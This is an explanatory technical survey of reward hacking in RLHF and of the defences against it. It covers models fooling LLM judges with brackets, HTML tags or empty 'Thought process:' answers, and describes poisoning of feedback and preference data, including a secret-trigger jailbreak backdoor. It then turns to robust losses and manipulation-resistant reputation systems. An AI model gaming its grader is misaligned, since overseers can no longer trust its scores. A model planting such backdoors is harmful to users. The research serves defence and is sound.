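At β = 0.2, the KL penalty keeps bizarre answers rare but still lets a good answer take over if it is already fairly common, so it protects well against flaws that only strange text can exploit. In an experiment in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a small judge model scored answers to school mathematics problems from 1 to 5. Without a restraint, the model being trained soon began to fool the judge with extra brackets and HTML tags, and its accuracy on the test questions peaked early while the judge's scores rose sharply. A KL penalty and a rule that discourages steep changes in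 the objective each prevented the worst of this, but the rule gave better final accuracy.

But the penalty affects common flaws and common virtues in the same way. If a tenth of a model's replies are already flattering and users reward them, they follow the right-hand column of the table, just as better answers would. A stronger penalty would hold back the flattery and the better answers alike.

Clipping limits the size of each training step. In Lyu and colleagues' runs, once an update had raised the probability of a rewarded token by 28 percent, raising it further brought no benefit in that step. The next step starts from the new probability, so these increases compound. At 28 percent per step, the probability of a one-token answer would rise from 0.001 percent to more than 10 percent in 38 steps. Clipping mainly keeps training stable and delays the point at which such an answer becomes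 common, which gives developers who are monitoring training time to notice it.

A bounded reward limits how much a single grade can count, as a rating form from 0 to 10 does. But an empty answer that fools the judge gets the same top reward as a perfect one. GRPO also partly undoes the bound, because it usually divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. In a group of eight answers with rewards of 0 or 1, an accepted answer has an advantage of 2.47 if it is the only one accepted, but only 0.54 if six are accepted. Multiplying or dividing every reward by ten would change neither number.

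Lyu and colleagues used clipped updates and rewards of 0 or 1, with no KL penalty, and the model still exploited the judges in a third of the main runs. This happened only on hard problems, which the original model had solved once or twice in eight attempts. On these, a falsely rewarded answer was often the only rewarded answer in its group and received about 2.6 times the advantage it would have had on easy problems.

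### Discounting doubtful advantages

Training makes an answer more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative, so an error that flips the sign does more harm than one that changes only the size. Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, therefore built a training rule that measures how much the reward model would have to change to flip the sign of an answer's advantage. The rule gives less weight to answers for which a small change would be enough.

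A reward model usually turns each answer into a long list of numbers, its features, and its last layer combines them into a score. Let A be an answer's advantage and D the distance between its features and the average features of its group. Changing the last layer's weights by an amount ε can change the advantage by at most εD. The smallest change that could flip the sign is therefore

Δ = |A| / D,

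and the rule multiplies the advantage by 1 − ε/Δ. For example, suppose two answers both have an advantage of 0.5, but one is at a distance of 1 from the group average and the other at a distance of 4. Their values of Δ are 0.5 and 0.125. With ε = 0.1, the typical answer keeps 80 percent of its advantage and the unusual one keeps 20 percent. With ε = 0.2, the multipliers are 0.6 and −0.6, so the rule makes the unusual answer less likely even though the reward model scored it above average. The team sets ε separately for each batch, based on the values of Δ that occur in it.

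Tests of the method covered summarising posts and following instructions, with a separate "gold" reward model standing in for true human preferences. In most settings the method achieved a higher win rate than the alternatives, which included training several reward models and giving less credit to answers on which their scores differ. It also takes less compute than training several reward models, and it doesn't need the original preference data.

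The method assumes that reward hacking often comes from advantages with the wrong sign, and that a small change to the last layer would reveal which ones are doubtful. It gives less protection when the reward model is confidently wrong. If the training data consistently favour flattery, a flattering answer can have a large Δ and keep almost all of its advantage. Ono and colleagues note that groups of reward models have the same weakness when they share an error. The method also needs access to the reward model's features, so it doesn't directly apply to a judge that returns only a yes or no.

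### When a noisy grader still teaches

A grader doesn't have to be perfect to be useful. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, studied graders that return 0 or 1 and make random mistakes. The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of correct answers that the grader accepts, and the false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of wrong answers that it accepts. In their mathematical model of GRPO, the direction of learning depends only on

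J = TPR − FPR.

A correct answer earns an average reward of TPR and a wrong one earns FPR, so J is the average benefit of being correct. Dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards changes the size of that benefit but not its sign. If p is the share of wrong answers, η the learning rate and σ the standard deviation, then p changes at the rate

−η (J/σ) [p(1 − p)]².

Wrong answers become rarer when J is above zero and come to dominate when it is below zero. As long as J stays positive, a smaller value only slows the improvement. A grader that accepts 70 percent of correct answers and 40 percent of wrong ones has a J of 0.3, so the model should improve. A grader that accepts 40 percent of correct answers and 50 percent of wrong ones has a J of −0.1, so the model should get worse.

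The team tested the prediction by adding random errors to reliable graders. On a set of school mathematics problems, a model that began with about 24 percent of answers correct reached 63 to 64 percent when J was positive, ended at 21 to 22 percent when J was close to zero, and fell to between 1 and 3 percent when J was negative. Programming tasks showed the same pattern. Among graders with J = 0.3, those that accepted many wrong answers did more damage than those that rejected many correct ones.

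According to Rad and colleagues, clipping doesn't change the sign of the effect. A KL penalty stops a model from becoming completely wrong when J is negative, but the model still ends up wrong more often than when it started.

A judge with a positive J can still have a specific flaw that the model learns to exploit. Lyu and colleagues measured judges on the model's ordinary answers and found a balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on correct and on wrong answers) of 0.93 to 0.99. That corresponds to a J of 0.86 to 0.98, far above the threshold, yet the model learned to exploit several of these judges. Rad and colleagues used random errors, so every wrong answer had the same chance of being accepted. A real judge may reject nearly all ordinary mistakes and still accept "Thought process:" most of the time.

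Such a pattern spreads when the judge accepts it more often than the other answers in its group. Suppose a judge accepts 95 percent of correct answers, almost no ordinary mistakes and 60 percent of answers that say only "Thought process:". On hard problems that the model solves 17 percent of the time, the judge accepts about 16 percent of ordinary answers, so the empty answer earns far more reward than average and spreads. On easy problems that the model solves 76 percent of the time, the judge accepts about 72 percent of ordinary answers, so the empty answer becomes less common. Once the empty answer has spread through the hard problems, a correct answer would still earn more reward, but the model may hardly ever produce one.

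## Poisoned user feedback and preference data

A model can learn to flatter users during training without any attacker, but users can also rate answers dishonestly to teach it something false. Researchers call this poisoning, which means putting misleading examples into a model's training data. Unlike false votes on a leaderboard, which change a model's rank, false ratings used in training can change what the model tells everyone.

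### Teaching a falsehood with prompts and ratings

Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Hypnosis*, tested how much an ordinary chatbot user could manipulate a model through feedback. Their attacker can write prompts and rate answers thumbs-up or thumbs-down, but can't write the model's answers or add training examples directly.

The attacker writes a prompt that makes the model choose more or less at random between a true answer and a false one, then upvotes the false answer and downvotes the true one. If the company later trains on these ratings, the model becomes more likely to give the false answer, even to people who ask about the subject normally.

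The attacker needs the model to give the false answer sometimes but not always. Let p be the probability of the false answer. At the start of training, a thumbs-up raises the log odds of that answer with a strength proportional to 1 − p, because an answer that is already almost certain can hardly become more likely. But the attacker can only reward the false answer when it appears, which happens with probability p. The average push per attempt is therefore proportional to

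p(1 − p).

Thumbs-down ratings on the true answer also give p(1 − p), since that answer appears with probability 1 − p and the push has strength p. This product peaks at 0.25, when both answers are equally likely, and is about 25 times smaller when p is 1 percent or 99 percent. A plain question therefore gives the attacker almost no false answers to reward, while ordering the model to state the falsehood makes that answer so likely that rewarding it teaches the model very little.

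Models generally complied when told to choose at random. GPT-5 gave the false answer 43 percent of the time and Qwen 2.5-7B 47 percent. Zephyr-7B, an open model, included it in 68 percent of its answers.

Hillel and colleagues ran their main experiments on Zephyr and checked the results on Qwen. In the standard design, they trained the model on 2,000 rated examples. Ten percent of these were poisoned, and the rest came from a public set of ordinary feedback. They used Kahneman–Tversky optimization (KTO), which learns from ratings of single answers.

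To measure an upper limit on the attack's effect, the first test let the attacker put the question and the false answer straight into the training data, without having to get the model to produce the answer. Afterwards the model chose the falsehood in 97 percent of multiple-choice trials and gave it in 93 percent of answers to open questions. Its score on a short test of general knowledge fell only from 63.2 to 62.9 percent, so an ordinary benchmark would not have revealed the attack.

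An ordinary user, with only prompts and ratings, did less well.

| False content | Falsehood chosen in multiple choice | Falsehood given to open questions |
|---|---|---|
| An invented animal | 51 to 65% (5% before training) | Model returned to its original answer |
| False financial news | 81% (34% before training) | Model returned to its original answer |
| Insecure code | 53% | 60% |

Each multiple-choice question had two options, so random guessing would pick the falsehood half the time. The model picked it 51 percent of the time, which means it no longer chose the truth about the invented animal more often but had not clearly adopted the falsehood. The rate rose to 65 percent when the attacker added the plain question to the end of each poisoned prompt, which probably helped the model connect the false answer with that question.

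The attack mostly failed to implant false facts when the model was asked open questions, which is how people usually use chatbots. The model kept its original answers even when 40 percent of its 5,000 training examples were poisoned. In a preliminary run with 10,000 examples, half of them poisoned, it gave the falsehood 16 percent of the time. The attack did work for the insecure code, which skips a standard security check when connecting to a website. The team suggests that shifting a model between two behaviors it already has is easier than overriding facts it has learned.

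Hillel and colleagues also repeated the invented-animal test with direct preference optimization (DPO). They call the effect comparable, but their figures are much lower, at 11 percent on multiple choice (relative to the model before training) and 5 percent on open questions. The training method may therefore matter more than they suggest.

### What earlier attackers had to control

In earlier attacks on preference data, the attacker had more power. In *Best-of-Venom* (Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues, 2024), the attacker adds complete preference pairs, including the answers, to a public dataset. The aim is to make a model mention a chosen company or group, such as Coca-Cola or refugees, favourably or unfavourably.

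The researchers used a language model to rewrite good answers so that they mentioned the target, and labelled the new versions as preferred. They added 3,500 such pairs to a dataset of 349,000 drawn from Reddit votes (about 1 percent), and 2,000 to a dataset of 44,000 judgments of helpfulness (about 5 percent). The poisoned reward models then preferred the rewritten answers to the original best answers in 80 to 95 percent of cases on average. On the helpfulness data, a reward model trained without the poisoned pairs did so in 14 to 31 percent of cases.

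Training amplified the effect. The team had the language model write 32 answers to each prompt, then trained it on the one with the highest reward. In most experiments, a single round at least doubled how often the model mentioned the target in the desired tone. Searching the data for poison didn't help much, because the planted answers closely resembled good ones. Using separate data for the reward model and the language model reduced the effect.

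In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, Rando and Tramèr (2023) studied a dishonest annotator who can write prompts and label answers but can't write the answers themselves. The annotator adds a secret word to harmful requests and marks the more harmful of two answers as better. This is meant to create a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when a trigger is present. Anyone who knows the word could then get the model to comply with harmful requests that it would still refuse from everyone else.

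Poisoning 212 examples, or 0.5 percent of the data, was enough to cut the reward model's accuracy at picking the safer answer from 75 to 44 percent when a secret word was present. Even with 10 percent of the data poisoned, the model stayed accurate on prompts without the word, so a normal accuracy test would not reveal the problem.

To pass the backdoor on to the language model, the attacker had to poison about 5 percent of the examples, or some 2,100. While the language model trains, it writes its own answers and the reward model scores them, so the attacker can no longer label them. The attack also relied on the developer reusing the annotator's prompts, including the secret word. Fewer poisoned examples were enough when the model trained for longer or the attacker targeted a single harmful topic.

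### A share of the data or a number of examples

One person would struggle to supply ten percent of a commercial feedback stream. Meta trained on about 100,000 messages with hearts, so an attacker would have needed to supply 10,000 of them. A company that trains on more feedback would seem even safer.

But the number of poisoned examples may matter more than their share of the data. When Hillel and colleagues mixed 100 poisoned examples about financial news with 10,000 ordinary ones, the model still chose the falsehood in 73 percent of multiple-choice trials, compared with 34 percent before training. They suggest that the poisoned examples all push the model in one direction, while ordinary feedback is mostly about other things and does little to counteract them.

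For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and gave larger models more text. They planted documents in that text to teach the models to write gibberish after a trigger phrase. This backdoor failed with 100 planted documents but worked at every model size with 250, although those 250 made up 0.0035 percent of the smallest model's standard training text and only 0.00016 percent of the largest model's.

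The pattern also held in fine-tuning, where the backdoor made a model comply with harmful requests. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples hardly changed how many poisoned examples the attacker needed.

On Arena, by contrast, the number of false votes needed grows roughly in proportion to the number of honest votes, because every vote on a model feeds into the same score. A language model can respond differently to each prompt, so even many clean examples without the trigger need not change how it responds to the trigger.

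The order of training examples also matters. After the team planted a backdoor that switched the model's language, further training on clean text slowly weakened it, much as later honest votes shrink a manipulated lead under Elo. Poisoned examples were less effective when many were packed into each training step, perhaps because the model needs many successive updates to learn the behaviour.

These results don't mean that 250 ratings could corrupt a commercial chatbot. Souly and colleagues gave their attacker control over the text the model learned from, and they didn't test whether backdoors planted in the original training would survive a company's later safety training. There was also no honest data to counteract the poisoned data about their trigger or about the animal that Hillel and colleagues invented. But honest users do ask about the stock market, and some would mark down a false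 answer.

Poisoned examples also matter only if they reach training. If a company collects ten million ratings and trains on 100,000 chosen at random, an attacker who wants 100 of their own ratings in the training data has to submit about 10,000. Meta's heart classifier also stood between the ratings and the model, and this kind of intermediate step made Rando and Tramèr's attack harder. Hillel and colleagues acknowledge that commercial systems may have safeguards they couldn't evaluate, and they contacted major providers about the weakness.

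### Training losses that allow for false labels

One defence changes the training loss to allow for the fact that some labels are wrong. Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, assume that each preference label has the same chance ε of being the wrong way round, and that the developer knows ε. As *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) sets it out, their method replaces the usual loss on a pair with

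[(1 − ε) × loss with the recorded label − ε × loss with the label reversed] / (1 − 2ε).

For example, suppose 10 percent of labels are wrong and the better answer leads by two points. The ordinary loss is 0.13 if the label is right and 2.13 if it is wrong, so its average is 0.33. The corrected loss is −0.12 for a right label and 2.38 for a wrong one. Its average is 0.9 × (−0.12) + 0.1 × 2.38, or 0.13, which is exactly the loss that clean labels would give. The effect of wrong labels cancels in the same way for any pair, because (1 − ε)² − ε² equals 1 − 2ε.

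The correction makes individual examples noisier, so the model needs more of them. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues prove that the gap between the trained model and the best possible one is at most of the order of

1/(1 − 2ε) × √(d/n),

where n is the number of comparisons and d is the number of parameters being trained. The proof assumes a simplified model and training data that cover the relevant answers well. The table shows what the first factor implies.

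| Wrong labels | Error bound grows by a factor of | Comparisons needed to keep the same bound |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.25 | 1.6 times as many |
| 20% | 1.67 | 2.8 times as many |
| 30% | 2.5 | 6.3 times as many |
| 45% | 10 | 100 times as many |

At 50 percent noise, the labels carry no information and the formula divides by zero. *The Hitchhiker's Guide* puts most real annotation noise at between 5 and 20 percent, where the downside is moderate. *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (2024) describes a related method that weights pairs differently in training, with a separate setting to control the weighting. The default value worked well in experiments, but developers may have to tune it for each task.

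An attacker concentrates false labels on particular questions. If 100 of 10,000 ratings are poisoned and all 100 concern one question, only 1 percent of the data is false, but every rating on that question may be false. A loss corrected for a 1 percent rate of false labels (ε = 0.01) barely differs from the ordinary loss.

Other work does not assume that errors are random and limits only the total amount of error. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) reports that Mandal and colleagues let an adversary manipulate both the answers and the feedback in a fixed fraction of the samples, while the adversary in work by Bukharin and colleagues and by Cheng and colleagues can only reverse preferences.

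It is more realistic to assume that an adversary can choose which comparisons to falsify. Under that assumption, limiting the total number of false comparisons can't protect every topic. If 1 percent of 100,000 comparisons are false, the attacker has 1,000 of them, enough to outnumber the honest judgments on any topic with only a few hundred. The model could then be wrong about that topic and still perform well on average. Good average performance can also hide a backdoor, because backdoors leave behaviour on ordinary prompts almost unchanged.

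### Estimating which annotators are reliable

A developer who knows which annotator gave each label can also estimate how reliable each annotator is. The method in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) assumes that every comparison has one true but unobserved result (A is better, B is better or a tie). It starts with a guess at the true results, estimates how often each annotator gets each kind of result right, uses those estimates to improve the guess, and repeats until the estimates barely change.

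Suppose one annotator, who is right 90 percent of the time, prefers answer A, and two others, who are right 60 percent of the time, prefer B. Ignoring ties, and with even odds beforehand, the odds that A is better are

(0.9/0.1) × (0.4/0.6)² = 4 to 1,

so A wins despite losing the vote. The method then gives the comparison more weight in training if reliable annotators agree on it. A comparison that splits them evenly still keeps half of the maximum weight.

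The team tested this on 10,461 comparisons from 227 annotators. For a Llama model with 8 billion parameters trained by DPO, the win rate on Arena-Hard rose from 43.7 to 46.6 percent. Most other tests also showed gains, but a Qwen model's Arena-Hard win rate fell from 78.2 to 77.1 percent. The method classed 29 percent of comparisons as ties, compared with 12 percent under simple voting, and left them out of training, so some of the benefit probably comes from discarding doubtful cases.

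Huang, Zong and colleagues mention adversarial labels as a possible source of error, but their experiments used existing annotations and included no attackers. Annotators with very few labels received the lowest reliability scores because the method had too little evidence about them. Such scores would reduce the influence of honest newcomers as well as that of a flood of new accounts.

As with am-ELO, colluding accounts could make themselves look reliable if they dominate a set of comparisons and always agree with each other. A more basic obstacle is that chatbot users normally rate replies in their own conversations, so a company rarely has several people's ratings of the same answer to compare.

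### Removing the incentive to exaggerate

Annotators may also distort their answers to make the model reflect their own tastes. A rule is strategyproof if no annotator can get a model they like better by misreporting their preferences. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that existing methods for learning from several annotators are not strategyproof.

In their worst case, one dishonest annotator can make the trained model almost useless to everyone on average. That annotator disagrees with the others and exaggerates a preference about a feature of the answers that nobody cares about. The exaggeration distorts the combined reward enough to change which answers win. Ordinary reward model training creates a similar incentive to misreport preferences, because it implicitly follows the Borda count, as Arena's ranking does.

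The team proves that, in the worst case, any strategyproof method with k annotators achieves at most 1/k of the best possible average benefit, or a tenth with ten annotators. The proof treats training as an election and uses a classic theorem of voting theory, under which a strategyproof rule must either always follow the same voter or always choose between the same two options. In the first case, all the other voters may want the opposite, and in the second, both options may be worthless to everybody. More data can't remove this limit, though typical results may be much better.

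The team therefore accepts a small incentive to lie to get better results. Their method fits a separate reward to each annotator and takes the median weight for each feature. Suppose five annotators give a feature the weights 1, 2, 3, 4 and 9. If the last one claims 100 instead of 9, the mean jumps from 3.8 to 22, but the median stays at 3. That annotator could move the median only by claiming less than 3, which would push the result further from what they want. The method also ranks possible models by the lowest benefit each could have, given the remaining uncertainty in the estimates.

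If each annotator judges n comparisons, an annotator can gain at most on the order of √(d/n) by lying, where d is now the number of features, multiplied by a factor for how well that person's comparisons cover the possible answers. The loss in average benefit has two parts. As the number of annotators k increases, the first part shrinks like √(d/k) and the second grows like k√(d/n). If the number of annotators doubles, each must therefore judge four times as many comparisons to keep the second part constant.

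These guarantees assume that every annotator's reward is a weighted sum of known features, and that a model can adjust each feature independently. They suit a small group of paid annotators better than millions of users who each rate a few replies. Each account also has equal weight in the median, so an attacker with more than half of the accounts controls the result.

### Inconsistent annotators and honest minorities

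Developers who remove unreliable annotators may also change the conclusions they draw from the remaining data. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found in *Position* that filtering out the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6 percent of prompts.

The ratings came from *PluriHarms*, for which Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people to rate the harmfulness of 150 prompts from 0 to 100. They chose mostly borderline prompts, so verdicts would change more easily than in ordinary safety data. Ghafouri and colleagues split the annotators into a more consistent and a less consistent half, then repeatedly drew groups of five people and took each group's majority vote, counting any rating above 50 as harmful.

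Compared with groups drawn from all annotators, the verdict changed on 17 of 150 prompts (11.3 percent) when only the more consistent half voted, and on 11 when only the less consistent half voted. Together these make 18.7 percent, so the headline figure seems either to add the two counts or to use a smaller set of prompts. If it adds them, removing inconsistent annotators changed the verdict on closer to one prompt in nine than one in five.

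The more consistent half of the raters scored prompts about 13 points higher on average, so filtering made the verdicts stricter. A developer who filtered only to remove random noise would also have changed the standard for harm. The team didn't test whether filtering produces a better reward model.

There is good evidence that some ratings are unstable. In another dataset, one person rated the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. When the PluriHarms annotators rated pairs of prompts with the same meaning but different wording, 17 percent of their paired ratings differed by more than 30 points.

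The filtering result relies on a less direct measure, which divides the variance of a person's ratings within one theme, such as privacy, by the variance expected if the prompts were grouped at random. But prompts on one theme can differ greatly in severity. Someone who judges each request by how dangerous it is would get a higher ratio than someone who rates everything on a theme alike, and could lose their vote for making careful distinctions.

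Some of the disagreement in these data is systematic. Li and colleagues found that people with more experience of online toxicity tended to rate prompts as more harmful, while more educated, male or liberal annotators tended to give lower ratings. These differences were small, with personal traits alone explaining about 2 percent of the variation. But a developer who discounts people for disagreeing with the majority may discount some who know more about a particular harm than the majority does.

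Checking whether annotators agree with themselves is fairer to such a minority. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest showing annotators 5 to 8 percent of their items twice, which raises the cost by about the same percentage. They also found that age, education, politics and other traits hardly predicted inconsistency, so this filter probably wouldn't single out one demographic group.

However, checking whether annotators are self-consistent doesn't expose an attacker who rewards the same false answer every time. Comparing annotators with one another is more likely to catch the attacker, but it gives an honest dissenter the same low score. To tell them apart, a developer needs evidence other than the majority's opinion, such as later outcomes that show whose ratings were right.

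## The Influence Limiter: raters who must earn their weight

Recommender systems for books or films often have such outcomes, because people who receive a recommendation may later rate the item themselves. *The influence limiter* (Resnick and Sami, 2007) uses these later ratings to set each rater's weight. New raters start with almost no influence and earn more by improving the system's predictions.

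At the time, people could already pay for favourable ratings on Digg, a site that recommended articles, through a side market. In *Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits*, a 2008 summary of their work, Resnick and Sami compare their solution to a prediction market, where a trader's profit depends on the price at the moment of the trade. Similarly, a rater's credit depends on what the system already predicted when the rating arrived, so it is affected by earlier ratings and the order in which they came.

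### How raters earn and spend credit

The algorithm makes predictions for one person, the target, or for a group that receives identical recommendations. Before each rating, the system has a prediction p, between 0 and 1, of whether the target will like an item. It then works out the prediction q that it would make if it took the new rating at full weight. If the rater's credit is R, the system moves only part of the way from p to q:

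w = min(1, R)

new prediction = p + w(q − p).

When the target later rates the item, y is 1 if they liked it and 0 if they didn't. The rater's credit then becomes

R + w[(y − p)² − (y − q)²].

The bracket is the squared error before the rating minus the squared error at q, so it is positive when q is closer to the truth. Every rater starts with a credit of c/n, where n is the number of fake identities the system should withstand and c is the total damage the designer will accept.

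With n = 100 and c = 1, a newcomer starts with a credit of 0.01. Suppose another rater has a good record and a credit of 0.80, and an attacker has reached 0.20 by rating honestly. The target will like items 1 and 3 and dislike item 2. Each prediction starts at 0.5, and an honest rating implies a prediction of 0.9 for a good item or 0.1 for a bad one.

On item 1, all three rate honestly. The newcomer moves the prediction from 0.5 to 0.504, the attacker then moves it to 0.583, and the experienced rater moves it to 0.837. They rate item 2 honestly in the same order. On item 3, the attacker waits until the others have raised the prediction to 0.9, then gives a false rating that points to 0.

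| Rater | Credit at the start | After item 1 | After item 2 | After item 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomer | 0.010 | 0.012 | 0.015 | 0.019 |
| Rater with a good record | 0.800 | 0.931 | 1.069 | 1.303 |
| Attacker | 0.200 | 0.247 | 0.305 | 0.003 |

The false rating lowers the prediction from 0.9 to 0.625 and loses the attacker nearly all their credit. A newcomer with a credit of 0.01 could have lowered it only to 0.891.

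### Why the total damage stays within the limit

A rater can never lose more than w on one item, because squared errors here lie between 0 and 1. Since w is never larger than R, no rater's credit can fall below zero.

The penalty is also at least as large as the damage. Squared error is convex, so moving a fraction w of the way towards a bad prediction adds at most w times as much error as moving all the way would. In the example, the attacker's penalty was 0.302 for raising the squared error by 0.130. For the same reason, a helpful rater never receives more credit than the improvement they caused.

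A rater's total net damage therefore can't exceed the credit they started with. Each identity starts with 0.01, so 100 identities can do at most 1 unit of net damage, however many items they rate. One unit is the squared error of a single completely wrong prediction. Resnick and Sami call a system (n, c)-robust if n fake identities can't cause more than c in immediate damage, summed over all items.

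This also stops an attacker from increasing their total credit by using one account to spoil a prediction and another to repair it. The second account can gain no more credit from the repair than the first lost by doing the damage.

### Building up credit in order to spend it

The limit applies to net damage, so an attacker who has been helpful can still do serious harm to a particular item. At full weight, someone who always rates first and predicts 0.9 for good items and 0.1 for bad ones earns 0.24 per item. Someone who completely reverses a prediction of 0.9 on a good item loses 0.99. Once the attacker has built up a reserve, about four helpful ratings make up for one complete reversal.

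The attacker can choose which ratings to reverse. The rule counts an error on an obscure film the same as an error on a film whose maker is paying for the attack, so the attacker can earn credit on items where accuracy matters little and use it on those where accuracy matters most. Research on reputation systems calls this strategic oscillation.

An attacker gains little by copying an experienced rater, because the prediction has usually moved by the time the copy arrives. But the attacker can rate obviously good items before anyone else does, and earn credit for information that honest raters would soon have supplied.

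This happened in the example. The attacker's three ratings reduced the squared error by 0.159 on the first two items and increased it by 0.130 on the third, so their immediate effect was a net reduction of 0.029. But without the attacker, the experienced rater would have corrected most of the error on the first two items anyway and earned more credit for it. The final squared errors on the three items would have totaled 0.053 instead of 0.182.

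Resnick and Sami acknowledge that their guarantee covers only the immediate change a rating makes to a prediction, not its indirect effects on later predictions. They consider these indirect effects a greater danger in recommender systems than in markets, because an attacker who knows the filtering algorithm can easily work out how a false rating will affect later predictions. They leave a rule that guards against such attacks to future work.

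### What honest newcomers lose

A small starting credit limits honest newcomers as much as attackers. While a rater's credit is below 1, it grows by a percentage with each useful rating. The newcomer in the example gains 24 percent per item, so reaching full weight from 0.01 takes 22 ratings. The next table repeats the calculation for larger attacks, with c = 1. The last column is the total squared error that the newcomer could have removed if the system had trusted them from the start.

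| Fake identities to withstand | Starting credit | Ratings needed for full weight | Avoidable squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01 | 22 | 3.8 |
| 10,000 | 0.0001 | 43 | 8.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.000001 | 65 | 14.0 |

If the system must withstand a hundred times as many identities, the wait grows by only about 21 ratings. Resnick and Sami proved the general result that the information the system discards from each honest rater, in total across all the items they rate, is at most of the order of log(n/c).

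The wait can still be long for raters who are only slightly informative. Suppose a newcomer is right 60 percent of the time, and their ratings imply a probability of 0.6 or 0.4. Their credit typically grows by about half a percent per item, so it takes roughly 900 ratings to rise from 0.01 to 1. Few people will rate that many items, though the total loss stays modest because each of those ratings contains little information.

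An honest newcomer also earns more reputation by rating early. If an experienced rater has already moved the prediction to 0.9, a newcomer who agrees earns none, even though the rating is correct.

### Why no rule can avoid the loss

Resnick and Sami (2008) proved in *The information cost of manipulation-resistance in recommender systems* that every (n, c)-robust rule must, in the worst case, discard on the order of log(n/c) information from each genuine rater. The Influence Limiter's worst-case information loss therefore can't be reduced by more than a constant factor.

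The proof uses attackers who rate at random. After a few items, some of them will have good records by luck, and the system can't reliably tell them from informed newcomers. Trusting both groups will let the lucky attackers do damage with their next ratings, while restricting both will lose what the informed newcomers know.

Suppose each item is equally likely to be good or bad, and 100 accounts guess at random. After five items, about three of them will have a perfect record. With a million accounts, about 1,000 will still have a perfect record after ten items, and about one after 20. The number of items needed to rule out luck grows with the logarithm of the number of accounts. Raters who are sometimes wrong take longer to identify. Someone who is right 60 percent of the time typically needs about 230 ratings before their record is 100 times more likely to have come from a rater that accurate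 than from a guesser.

An attacker with unlimited identities can create enough guessing accounts for some of them to reach any number of correct ratings a system requires. Resnick and Sami conclude that a recommender robust against unlimited fake identities would have to discard all the information from genuine raters. In the Influence Limiter, the starting credit c/n would shrink to zero, and since credit grows by a percentage of what a rater already has, nobody could earn any. If the designer kept the starting credit at 0.01 instead, 10,000 fake accounts could do 100 units of damage.

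Records of past behaviour therefore work only if something also makes identities scarce. In *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing*, Prost (2026) concludes that the same is true of rate limits and of rules that make reputation slow to gain and quick to lose. He also cites Friedman and Resnick, who show that when people can easily replace their pseudonyms, a community has to distrust newcomers, which is inefficient. They describe one alternative, which is to give each person a free pseudonym that they can't replace.

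### Outcomes, missing outcomes and differences in taste

The Influence Limiter also needs a later outcome that the attacker doesn't control. A single target has no reason to lie about which films they enjoyed, since false reports would worsen their own recommendations. A group target is less safe because an attacker might join the group and report false outcomes.

The Influence Limiter can't penalize a false rating if the target never rates the item. An attacker who persuades the target to skip a good film therefore loses no reputation. False praise is riskier for the attacker, because the target is more likely to watch the film and be disappointed. Resnick and Sami list selection bias among the problems still to solve.

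A more basic difficulty for AI leaderboards such as Arena is that no later verdict shows which of two answers was better. Arena could use its settled ranking as the outcome, but then an attacker with enough votes could influence both the ratings and the standard for judging them. The Influence Limiter is better suited to tasks with an independent check. For example, annotators' early judgments of a program can be compared with whether the program later works.

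Even honest raters earn credit only if their ratings help predict the target's. A rater whose tastes are unrelated to the target's contributes nothing and can lose credit. Keeping separate credits for each target prevents this from harming the rater's standing with other targets, but each target then has to rate enough items to show which raters are useful. Combining evidence from several targets would speed this up, though Resnick and Sami left open how to do it safely.

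### Christiano's guarantee for every honest group

In many online communities, the same raters can't repeatedly advise the same target. *Provably manipulation-resistant reputation systems* (Christiano, 2016) describes a reputation system that works without such repeated advice. In its model, the system offers a user a resource, such as a merchant or a film, and the user accepts or rejects it. The user's payoff is between −1 and 1 for accepting and 0 for rejecting.

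The guarantee compares a group of honest users, H, with what they could have achieved if they had known from the start whom to trust. An earlier version, Christiano (2014), in *Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems*, states it for N users and T interactions. When payoffs lie between −1 and 1,

payoff of H ≥ best payoff of H − a constant × (N T²)^(1/3).

The best payoff is what the members of H would have received by interacting only with each other and with the resources that suited them. If k is the average number of interactions per user, T/N, the loss is a constant times N k^(2/3). Each additional dishonest user therefore adds an amount of the order of k^(2/3) to the honest group's loss, however large the community is.

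Christiano also proved that no system can reduce this loss below the order of k^(1/2). As in Resnick and Sami's proof, the difficulty is that some partners with purely random payoffs look good in hindsight, but the system can't tell in advance which ones. The table leaves out the constants, so it shows how the losses grow, not their exact size.

| Interactions per user | Cost per user, k^(2/3) | Cost per interaction | Lower limit per user, k^(1/2) |
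|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.6 | 0.46 | 3.2 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 0.10 | 32 |
| 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 0.01 | 1,000 |

The guarantee still holds when most users are malicious, but each honest user's share of the loss is larger. If only a tenth of users are honest, that share is ten times the figure in the table. At 1,000 interactions, it would equal the largest payoff an honest user could have earned, so the guarantee becomes useful only after more interactions. The Influence Limiter's bound of c/n per identity doesn't grow with the number of items, so it is stronger where the same raters keep advising the same target.

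The 2014 system stores a probability P that each pair of participants should interact, starting at 1. A learning algorithm uses past payoffs to choose a "cut" C and a "join" J for each pair, and changes the probability to

P − C × P + J × (1 − P).

If P is 0.8, C is 0.2 and J is 0.1, for example, the new probability is 0.66.

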